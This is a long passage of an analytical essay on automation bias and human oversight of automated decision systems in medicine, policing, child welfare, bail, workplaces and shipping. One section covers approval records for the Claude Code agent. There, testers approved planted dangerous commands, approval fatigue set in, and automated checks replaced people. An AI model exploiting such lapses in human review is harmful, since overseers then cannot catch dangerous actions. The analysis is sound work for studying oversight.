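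The rule does not remove the pressure, though, because a radiologist who records that a scan is clear and then sees a flag still has reason to fear a lawsuit. She might also record vaguer first judgments if she expects a lawyer to read them.

### Weighing the harm against the benefit

In most of these experiments, researchers choose which wrong advice doctors receive. The results can therefore show how doctors respond to errors but not how much harm the errors do in practice, which depends on how often the aid is wrong. Suppose that readers respond as in the eye-tracking study, detecting 39% of the cancers an AI misses instead of 71%. If the AI misses ten of every 100 cancers, readers would detect about three fewer of those ten. Raising detection of the other 90 by four percentage points would more than make up for that. If the AI misses 30, detection of the other 70 would have to rise by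 about 14 points.

Doctors who see automated advice can correct many more errors than they introduce. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from images and could revise them after seeing an AI's. They corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had given the correct diagnosis in 33 of those 46 cases, so at most 13 were cases of over-reliance. The clinicians also rejected the AI's advice 104 times, and 71 of the resulting diagnoses were wrong, so they probably made more errors by rejecting the advice than by following it.

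Trials in real clinics measure the total effect, including any harm from automation bias. The largest trial Sánchez reviews randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to standard reading by two people. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and did 44% fewer readings. If the AI had led them to overlook many other cancers, more should have come to light before the next screening. The rate of these cancers was slightly lower with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), though the difference could be due to chance.

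So wrong advice can mislead readers badly without making the aid harmful overall. The trial does not rule out automation bias. Readers may have missed some women's cancers because the AI missed them, while a larger number of other women benefited. The trial also did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Using an aid may also make doctors worse at working without it. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. But at four Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics began using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterward. The study compared two three-month periods and followed only 19 doctors, so a change in the patients or the season could explain the drop. If doctors do get worse at working alone, comparing them with and without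 the aid will overstate its benefit more the longer they have used it.

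## Records of how often officials and users overrule deployed systems

An organization that uses an automated system every day has a log of what the system recommended and what its staff did. It can use this log to calculate an override rate, the share of recommendations that the staff did not follow. Unlike researchers running an experiment, the organization seldom knows which recommendations were wrong.

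A low override rate can have causes other than over-reliance. Suppose clerks in three council offices all overrule their fraud software on 3% of claims. In the first office, the software is wrong on 3% of claims and the clerks catch every mistake. In the second, it is wrong on 20% and the clerks rarely open a file. In the third, it is also wrong on 20%, and the clerks notice most of the mistakes but rarely correct them because their manager counts overrides.

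If clerks overruled the software on 3% of claims and an independent audit found that it was wrong on 20%, the clerks must have accepted wrong decisions on at least 17%. But the audit could not show whether they had missed the mistakes or been afraid to correct them.

### Spain's 95%

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer marks 39 indicators as present or absent, and the software returns one of five risk levels, which determines how much protection the woman gets. The officer can accept the level or change it. González Álvarez, López Ossorio and colleagues (2018) report in *Integral Monitoring System in Cases of Gender Violence* that officers agree with the software about 95% of the time, a figure from a 2014 doctoral thesis. Three of the paper's four authors worked for the ministry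 that runs VioGén.

Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, concludes from the same figure in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) that officers are delegating their decisions to the system. It also cites a suggestion that officers question the score less when they are busy. The 95% is the share of scores left unchanged, but Eticas describes it as the share of officers who left the score unchanged. A few sceptical officers could have made most of the changes.

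Some of the agreement comes from the way VioGén works. The software calculates the risk level from the officer's own answers, so the two start from the same view of the case. An officer who expects the level to be too low could also mark another indicator as present, and the log would show agreement. According to González Álvarez and colleagues, officers may raise the level but never lower it. If that rule already applied when the 95% was calculated, an officer who thought a level was too high had no way to record the disagreement.

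The software's accuracy does not by itself explain why officers agree with it so often. In tests of a later version of the initial questionnaire, a woman who was attacked again had a higher score than one who was not about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With accuracy this modest, one might expect an officer who has interviewed the woman to disagree with the software more than once in 20 cases. But an officer whose own predictions were no better than the software's would have little reason to overrule it.

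Outcomes do not show whether officers rely too heavily on VioGén's scores either. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries the findings of a New York Times investigation, reports that about 8% of women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk, and 14% of those at low risk, said they had been harmed again. Those figures are alarming, but they do not prove that the scores were wrong, since a low risk is still a risk. In a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed, 55 of the women had a negligible or low score. Women with those scores made up 83% of active cases, so they seem to have been killed less often, relative to their numbers, than women with higher scores. Judging over-reliance would require knowing how many of the 55 cases contained a warning that an officer saw, or should have seen, and did not act on,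 which a count of overrides can't show.

The 95% figure also predates the police protocol that the SES, Spain's state secretariat for security, issued in January 2025 for a successor system, VioGén-2. Officers may not treat the new system as they treated the old one.

### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

Researchers can sometimes learn more from a fault in a working system than from its normal logs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied such a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on the child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which software calculated from the family's public records. If the software predicted that a child was especially likely to be removed from home, it labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and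 the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

For some time, the software wrongly read certain items in the records as zero, so it showed some workers scores that were too high or too low. No ethics committee would have let De-Arteaga and colleagues create these errors on purpose. Because the county later worked out the correct scores, they could compare calls that had looked alike on the screen but should have had different scores.

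| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Highest risk by the corrected score, before the software | 58% |
| Highest risk by the corrected score, after the software | 71% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled "mandatory" on the screen, but not by the corrected score | 57% |

The workers did not follow the software blindly. They closed about a third of the cases it labelled mandatory, although each closure needed a supervisor's approval, and they did so more often when the label was wrong. They were even better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second, so the workers had apparently noticed a real difference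 between the families.

The workers could notice the fault because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records in a separate database, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers hired later might not do as well.

The results are less reassuring about families whom the software wrongly labelled as high-risk. Workers investigated 57% of them, almost the same share as they had investigated among the highest-risk families before the software was introduced. Workers would have investigated some of these families anyway, since a family just below the cutoff is not low-risk. But except at the very top of the scale, they did not clearly correct scores that were too high. The records fit two explanations. Workers may have found missing history easier to spot than exaggerated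 risk. They may also have thought it safer to investigate a family unnecessarily than to explain later why they had closed a case the software had labelled mandatory.

Workers investigated the highest-risk families about equally often whatever score the screen showed, even when it was far too low, which suggests the displayed score did not influence these decisions. Yet the share of such families investigated rose from 58% to 71% in the month the software arrived and stayed high. Workers may have learned from using the software to pay more attention to the kinds of history it used. Alternatively, the fault did not affect families at random, so those with badly wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that made them easy to recognise.

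The test also treats the corrected score as the right answer, though it is only a better prediction. A worker who ignored a correct score because the caller had clearly made up the story would count as rejecting good advice.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of similar mistakes, in which Maryland judges received sentencing recommendations containing calculation errors. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but were more likely to follow mistakenly low ones for violent offences. Like the hotline workers, they corrected errors unevenly, but in the opposite direction.

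### A recommendation that shares the blame

An override rate counts disagreements but doesn't measure how much a system changes people's decisions. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated that influence for bail judges in Kentucky. Within a day of an arrest, these judges decide in a phone call of a few minutes whether the defendant must post money to leave jail before trial. An official could tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that defendants with low or moderate risk should not have to post money. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how the algorithm calculated risk.

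Albright could therefore compare how decisions changed for defendants who gained a recommendation and for those who did not. Releases without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change among high-risk ones. Albright also compared defendants who scored 13, which counted as moderate risk, with nearly identical defendants who scored 14, which counted as high. When the recommendation arrived, the gap in lenient decisions between the two groups grew by about 40% of the earlier rate of such decisions. This growth is stronger evidence of the recommendation's effect than the gap itself, because judges had always heard different labels for the two scores.

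The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change might have come from judges hearing the level for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges seemed to have used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law. After accounting for the remaining cases, Albright concludes that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants near the upper boundary. Albright also excluded offences for which the same law told police to stop making arrests, because losing those cases would have changed the mix of defendants.

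Despite this large effect, judges still overrode the recommendation about half of the time. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that judges had released only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail just before the law, and a 50% rise would bring that to 48%. Anyone who looked only at the override rate would have thought that judges were ignoring the recommendation.

Albright argues that the recommendation made the consequences of a lenient mistake less serious for the judge, who can share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant commits a crime. This is the reverse of the penalty model, in which a mistake has more serious consequences for someone who overruled a tool.

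Judges' behaviour fits this account better than the idea that they learned something about the defendants, because the algorithm's prediction was the same before and after. In one of Albright's checks, the defendants faced only minor charges and had none of the algorithm's risk factors. Judges could easily have recognised these defendants as low-risk without the algorithm, but lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

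The evidence that judges followed the recommendation to avoid blame is weaker. A judge might follow the legislature's recommendation because she thinks she ought to, even if nobody would ever blame her. The law also required judges to give a reason for rejecting it, which took a little effort, although a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Judges may also have learned from the recommendation that the state considered a moderate risk acceptable, which they could not tell from the word "moderate" alone. Albright quotes a report that New York judges routinely said they released people only because the law forced them to. Those judges may have been avoiding blame or describing the law as they understood it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, offers some support for Albright by describing how judges use risk scores to manage their legitimacy.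 A stronger test would be whether judges about to face an election responded more than other judges.

If fear of blame did explain the change, the recommendation relieved a pressure the judges already felt, and their compliance is hard to call over-reliance. A judge who had been jailing harmless people to protect her reputation might make better decisions once the legislature gave her an excuse to stop.

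### When nobody knows the right decision

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) studied bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done when they overruled it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. A lower override rate in that court would probably have meant fewer mistakes.

Such a finding is hard to obtain, because a court never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues had to develop new statistical methods to deal with this. The Allegheny records have the same gap, since nobody visited the families whose cases the workers closed. In Spain, a woman with a high score gets more police protection, so if her former partner leaves her alone, the score may have been wrong or the protection may have worked.

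Despite these gaps, researchers can learn things from records that they cannot learn from a laboratory experiment. The hotline workers had real supervisors, and their decisions could have left a real child in danger. The Kentucky law applied to every judge at once and stayed in force, while an experiment usually ends before people have settled into a routine.

Even a trial in a real court may not show what would happen if the court adopted a system fully. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a risk score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants alike might ignore a score she sees for half of her cases, but come to depend on it if she saw it for all of them. The trial would then understate the score's influence. Raji and Liu support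 this possibility with a model and simulations, but they do not show that it happened with that judge.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, produce much larger records of people agreeing with a machine. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user to approve each action. Users who tired of the requests could let it act without asking.

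Experienced users let AI agents run without any approvals more often than new users do. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026, showing that new users did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had used the agent for about 750 sessions. Anthropic's own account, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that users steadily gain trust, but adds that some may simply be changing a default setting they never liked. The most experienced users are also people who found the agent good enough to keep using, so the comparison does not show that any one person became more trusting.

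The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that new users check each action before it happens and so seldom need to step in afterwards, while experienced users let the agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Fewer approvals therefore need not mean less oversight. A programmer who reads the agent's plan, watches its progress and stops it twice may be supervising it better than one who clicks "approve" 100 times without reading. But stopping the agent works only if the user is watching and the damage can be undone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it goes wrong more often.

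Users often seem to approve requests with little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests to perform an action but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most commands are harmless and a careful user should approve them. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users check some requests more carefully than others, though they may reject a plan because they have thought of a better one, not because they have spotted a danger.

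To test whether people would catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue". Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, because people who click without reading get through more requests and so may be more common among those who reach the fiftieth.

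Anthropic was arguing for a feature that replaces most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a disaster would have done them no harm, and programmers may take more care with their own code. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% is very low for a command that was meant to be obviously dangerous. Nobody was punishing the testers for refusing, so they probably didn't approve the commands under pressure. More likely, they stopped reading after dozens of harmless requests.

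Approval records will probably become less informative. Claude Code's approval logs now leave out most of what the agent does. By June 2026, about half of active users of its command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking for approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default for most individual and team subscribers.

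### Laws that require a human overseer

Lawmakers often respond to the risk of machine error by requiring a person to oversee the machine. The European Union's AI Act does so for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that the overseer can detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

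These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

Skitka taught students about such errors and found that being aware of a bias offers only modest protection against it. Article 14 also requires that an overseer be able to override the system, but it doesn't specify what her employer may do to her afterwards. A clerk could have everything the article lists, including a working override button, while her manager counts how often she presses it.

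Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. Experiments show that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its decisions worse when they step in. Requiring oversight therefore makes a flawed system look safe and lets an agency blame the overseeing official for its own decision to adopt the system. Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate, and that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

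The Allegheny study is the best counterexample, since its hotline workers caught many wrong scores in an ordinary office. In a summary of research on risk assessment in courts, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute also objects that many studies assume without evidence that officials rely on these tools uncritically, when judges differ widely in how far they follow them. But this variation doesn't show that judges correct the tools' mistakes. The institute also reports that judges' selective use of Kentucky's tool increased racial disparities in releases, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges' overrides were no improvement.

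People can therefore oversee a machine, contrary to the strongest version of Green's argument. The hotline workers had their own source of information and knew how to do the job without the software, whereas the testers who approved dangerous commands faced a stream of nearly identical requests and had little reason to read the next one. A law requiring "human oversight" in both settings will get very different results, which is a good reason to accept Green's demand for evidence.

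An agency could collect that evidence by planting a few known errors among its real cases, making sure none could take effect, and counting how many its staff corrected. If staff corrected few, the agency would still have to find out whether they had missed the errors or had seen them and thought it wiser to say nothing.

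## Surveys and interviews of people who work under automated systems

Staff who leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected may be willing to explain why. For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors on Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline, and watched most of them at work, about five years after the county introduced its risk score. Screeners recommend whether to investigate a report, and supervisors make the final decision.

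### Keeping overrides low on a child-protection hotline

Several workers felt they should not disagree with the score "too often". An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the "mandatory" label. The workers did not know whether the team had a limit in mind, but believed they had crossed it in some months. One supervisor said screeners asked whether they had to assign a case for investigation when the score was high but the allegation was minor. The supervisor would talk it through with them, "because you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some screeners and supervisors said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own best judgment.

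Misplaced trust cannot explain those decisions, because the workers had reviewed the cases and thought the software was wrong. They were in the same position as the council clerk whose manager counts her overrides. An unstated limit on overrides may restrain people more than a stated one, since a cautious worker will stay well below where she imagines it to be. An unstated limit is harder to call coercion, at least on Nozick's account, which requires someone to announce a consequence.

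Anyone who rejected a mandatory investigation also had to write down the reasons. The tool's designers intended this to prompt reflection, but staff found it tedious, and because the form appeared only when someone disagreed, it made disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing. Some had stopped reporting possible errors because the replies seemed dismissive or only explained why the score was right. The workers believed they disagreed with the software less than they once had.

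Pressure also came from caseworkers, who have to investigate the families. They sometimes complained to one supervisor about cases the supervisor had sent them only because of pressure from above. Staff could also disagree with the score without adding to the override count. One worker did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" when entering them, if that would unfairly raise the score. The log would then show that the worker agreed with the score, but not that the worker had helped to keep it down.

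De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of the same hotline did not establish whether workers investigated wrongly labelled families because they missed the errors or because they thought it safer to investigate. The interviews make caution a more plausible explanation, though they took place years after the software was introduced. Workers could still resist the pressure. In the earlier study they closed many of the cases labelled mandatory, and *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's human services department, states that supervisors "regularly" override the default decisions.

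Interviews with thirteen people in one office cannot show how common this pressure is. Kawakami and colleagues left participant codes off the most sensitive quotations to protect the workers, so readers cannot tell how many people made those remarks. The study also did not measure how often staff gave in to the pressure, or whether the resulting decisions were wrong. A supervisor who ordered an investigation against her own judgment may have found a child in danger. People may also overstate the pressure when they look back, because it is more flattering to say they felt forced than to admit they didn't look closely.

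### Software that rewards and punishes

Larger surveys show how many employers have the means to apply such pressure. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "algorithmic management" to mean software that fully or partly automates a manager's tasks. The survey covered 15 uses, from allocating shifts to sanctioning poor performance. Because partial automation counts, "sanctioning" could cover both a program that cuts a bonus automatically and one that lists slow workers for a manager to warn.

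*The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) gives the figures for particular uses. The European column combines the four European countries.

| Use of software | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sanction poor performance | 67% | 4% |
| Reward good performance | 83% | 13% |
| Show a performance leaderboard | 50% | 7% |
| Track the speed of work | 72% | 15% |
| Monitor the content or tone of conversations | 55% | 6% |

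In Japan, 1% of firms used software to sanction poor performance. The OECD's summary does not break sanctions down by country, but its average of 14% across the six countries matches Stan's figures: (67 + 4 × 4 + 1) / 6 = 14. The United States accounts for about four-fifths of that average.

Stan attributes the gap between the United States and Europe to the law. The OECD summary gives regulation as only one possible reason why firms avoid such tools, along with the attitudes of firms and workers and talks between employers and workers' representatives. Managers whose firms used no algorithmic management most often cited cost as the reason. The second most common reason was staff resistance in Europe and Japan and a lack of skills in the United States. Resistance from European workers, perhaps supported by the law, may therefore be limiting the use of these tools.

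Some of the gap may also come from some managers saying yes too readily. More than three-quarters of the American managers said their firms had at least ten of the 15 uses, and very few reported fewer than eight. It would be surprising if so many different businesses had adopted most of the list.

American workers report much less monitoring than the OECD survey found. In Hertel-Fernandez's *Estimating the prevalence of automated management and surveillance technologies at work* (2024), a survey of 1,273 workers, 37% said their employer electronically monitored their productivity at least some of the time. Both surveys could be right, since a firm may monitor only some of its staff, and workers may not know they are monitored. The OECD survey also left out workplaces with fewer than 20 people, according to Stan.

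In Europe the mismatch is reversed, with workers reporting more monitoring than firms do. Only 6% of firms said that they monitored the content or tone of conversations, but Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 12% of EU workers say their employer monitors their calls or emails. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 12% includes central and eastern European countries, some of which have the most digital monitoring, and because an employer can log calls without analysing what anyone says. The transatlantic gap is probably real, but the figures of 67% and 4% may exaggerate it.

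Even an accurate figure would not measure pressure to comply. A warehouse worker who gets an automatic warning for slow picking is under pressure to work faster, not to accept advice she believes is wrong. The OECD's list of 15 uses does not include penalising staff who depart from a recommendation. That pressure arises when an employer combines two of the uses, for example when software tells a worker what to do and her performance score depends on whether she does it. Most American firms in the survey have the tools to do this, but the survey did not measure how many do.

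### Scores for every call

Software now scores workers' conversations in British call centres, where supervisors used to judge them by listening to a sample. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of more than 700 call-centre workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents had their voices constantly recorded. This recording typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software judges the feeling expressed in a call.

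Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives at eight call centres, who said these scores could change the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. On a typical bonus of £200 a month, that would be £80. The 40% figure comes from the interviews, not the survey, so it does not show what a typical agent stands to lose.

Some workers reported unexplained drops in their scores. Managers and software suppliers usually say that the software analyses only the technical content of a call, but many representatives suspected that it also responds to tone or accent. A representative who cannot see the criteria has to guess what raises her score. She might sound relentlessly cheerful to a bereaved customer because she thinks cheerfulness scores well, though her employer never asked for it and it may not raise her score.

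Call centres differ in how easily an agent can ask a manager to review a call with a bad score. Workers seemed to feel less negative about the software where they could more easily challenge a score and a manager could correct it. This is plausible because an agent who can get an unfair score removed has less reason to put the software's preferences before the customer's. But employers that allow challenges may also treat their staff better in other ways, and Pannini and Benassi report how workers felt, not whether the corrected scores were more accurate. They add that many managers seemed to understand little about how the scoring worked, which would limit how well they could correct it.

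Few American workers seem to have a formal right to such corrections. For *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) surveyed 1,634 union members in early 2025. Only 12% said their union contract let them correct data collected by tracking tools. Some 38% knew of at least one contract term about these tools, such as a duty to notify workers, but another 42% did not know whether their contract had any. Coverage could therefore be much higher, though workers who don't know they have a right to corrections are unlikely to be bolder about challenging a score because of it.

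Members who reported a right to correct data were more likely to feel that they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. Those who reported a right to dispute decisions made with the data were also more likely to feel that they understood the tools, but no more likely to feel that they had a say. The rights did not necessarily cause these feelings, because members who take an interest in their contract may both know more about their rights and feel that they have more say.

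Both studies depend partly on unions. Union representatives are likely to hear from members with complaints, and workers without a union usually have no contract terms of this kind.

Surveys of stress measure over-reliance even less directly. Hertel-Fernandez's 2024 survey found that monitoring used to discipline workers was much more strongly related to poor health and well-being than monitoring used for safety or to improve performance. But anxious workers may be quicker to see monitoring as punitive. The OECD's *AI and work* reports that among workers who knew of AI-related data collection, 62% in finance and 56% in manufacturing felt more pressure to perform because of it. How that pressure affects their use of automated advice depends on what counts as performing well. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues, holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors, but holding them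 accountable for speed did not.

### Being told to use AI

Some employers now make learning about AI part of an employee's review. In *$3 billion Remote CEO told every employee to take a five-hour AI course* (Fortune, 22 November), Royle (2026) reported that Remote's chief executive, Job van der Voort, had required all staff to take the course. He told the magazine, "AI will run the world so it's about getting with the times." Anyone who did not take the course would fall short of expectations in their performance review.

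Remote's rule, as reported, requires people to take a course, not to accept what an AI tells them. If the course teaches people how AI goes wrong, it may reduce over-reliance, as Skitka's explanation of errors modestly did. An employer can also require people to use a tool but leave them free to discard its output. A rule pressures people to comply only if it rewards them for agreeing with the tool or penalises them for disagreeing.

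Employees may struggle to tell which of these an employer wants. *‘It basically underlies everything we do in HR’* (Dobson, 2026) describes a report which found that half of the companies that had added AI requirements to non-technical jobs had never formally told their employees. A worker who has to infer the rule may assume a stricter one than her manager intended, as the hotline staff perhaps did with overrides.

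Fear can also make people pretend to rely on AI more than they do. *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026) reports research showing that some workers exaggerate their AI skills because they fear losing their jobs. A worker who writes a report herself and credits an AI is responding to pressure without over-relying on AI. If people also exaggerate how much they use AI, surveys of AI use will overstate their reliance.

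A requirement to use a tool can become pressure to accept its output if the employer also raises the workload. Suppose a council clerk works seven and a half hours a day and decides 30 claims, spending 15 minutes on each. The council then gives her an AI that drafts every decision, and raises her target to 50. Checking a draft properly takes 12 minutes, and accepting it unread takes two. To meet the target, she can check at most 35 drafts and must accept the other 15 unread. Her manager can truthfully say that she is free to reject any draft, and a count of her overrides would not show that she accepted some drafts without reading them.

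### Why managers want such rules

Managers have reasons for using these systems besides control. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers said that algorithmic management improved the quality of their decisions, partly because they had more information and could decide faster. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025), the working paper on the survey, also mentions greater consistency and objectivity as possible benefits.

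Workers also care about consistency. A supervisor who chooses which calls to listen to can pick a friend's best ones and a rival's worst ones, whereas software that scores every call by the same rule leaves less room for favouritism. American managers commonly said that the tools reduced bias in decisions, but managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or a net increase in bias. Software can also be consistently unfair, for example by marking down an agent's accent on every call.

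A similar argument supports keeping overrides low. Whether a woman gets help with her rent should not depend on which clerk opens her file. Staff may also be worse than the software at spotting exceptions, as Angelova and colleagues found for most of the bail judges they studied. A manager who counts overrides may therefore improve the average decision, even if some of her staff now approve decisions they know are wrong.

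The manager could get much of that benefit with less pressure by reviewing a random sample of all decisions, whether or not the clerk had followed the software. A clerk who expected to explain a careless acceptance as often as a careless override would have little reason to prefer either. The review would take time, though, and she would need some way to judge each case without relying on the score.

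Nearly two-thirds of managers using algorithmic management reported at least one concern about it, most often that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision (28%). And 27% said that people could not follow the software's logic. Almost two-thirds of firms said that they consulted workers or their representatives. But *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory body to the OECD, points out that the firms mainly consulted managers. Pannini and Benassi found that call centres often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt the software.

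### What the law covers

Euronews (2025) reported in October that European law on algorithmic management was largely limited to gig work for platforms such as Uber. A directive that the EU passed in 2024 bars platforms from dismissing workers on the basis of an algorithm's decision. The OECD describes an active debate about wider legislation, following a call from European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. Ideas under discussion include a right to information about these systems and a ban on collecting certain kinds of data.

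The EU's AI Act, including its duty of human oversight, covers only AI. The OECD notes that many kinds of software can manage workers and that they are "not necessarily AI-powered". Stan reports that most of the tools in the survey are not AI. A simple program that deducts a point for every late delivery can harm a driver as much as one that uses AI.

The OECD describes the United States as having a patchwork of agency enforcement and state and local rules, and Pannini and Benassi write that Britain has no law specific to AI. In both countries, a worker's ability to challenge a score may depend on her union contract or her manager's goodwill.

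Even a general ban on dismissal by algorithm might not protect the clerk who fears her annual review. Her manager reads the override count and writes the review, so a person decides to mark her down. To help her, a law or contract would have to limit what employers can do to staff who overrule the software in good faith.

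## Accident investigations, public inquiries and court cases

A court can order an employer to hand over its emails and performance targets, and so check whether it punished staff for overruling its software. A survey can't check this. Accident investigators can examine the equipment and question the crew. These findings often give far more detail than an experiment about why particular people followed a machine. But courts and investigators examine only cases where something has gone wrong, so the cases are not typical.

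### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers on watch thought the ship was 17 nautical miles from where it was. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

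About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which pushed the ship off course by about half a mile an hour for the next 33 hours.

The receiver chirped for one second and then showed "SOL" and "DR" in small letters for the rest of the voyage. It was in the chart room, away from the main console, and the installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for that mark.

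The officers relied on a different alarm, which would sound if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's estimate. But the autopilot made its estimate by dead reckoning too, using the same compass and speed readings. The two positions agreed, so the alarm did not sound.

Every hour, the officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart, but they took it from the GPS receiver and so copied its error. They could have checked it against Loran-C, a separate system that used radio signals from land and seems to have worked throughout. The second officer testified that he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to check the GPS. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. and found them about a mile apart. His account is hard to believe, because by then the ship must have been well over ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that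 nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two systems.

The officers' behaviour so far is an example of complacency. The GPS had worked well for about three years, and they had stopped checking it against any independent source, much as people in the simulator experiments stopped watching a reliable routine.

The last few hours look more like automation bias, because the officers had contrary evidence and discounted it. At about 6:45 p.m. the chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The echo probably came from a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing the buoy, but he told the captain that the ship had passed the entrance buoy.

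The second officer took over at 8 p.m. He never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he trusted the GPS, which showed the ship on course, and that the radar might have missed the buoy. He had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier, though, and may not have wanted to admit the miss to the captain. His lookouts then reported a yellow light, several high red lights, which were on Nantucket, and finally blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged each report but did nothing.

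The NTSB found that the probable cause included the officers' overreliance on automation, the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course, the company's failure to train its officers properly, and flaws in the design of the bridge system.

Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, object that such findings blame people for missing warnings that did not look like warnings at the time. The letters "DR" were about a sixth of the size of the position figures, so an officer reading the position could easily miss them. The captain had visited the bridge several times and corrected nothing, which would have reassured everyone. The second officer would have seen Nantucket on the radar's 12-mile range, but he had reduced the range to six miles, which is normal near land because it makes nearby dangers easier to see.

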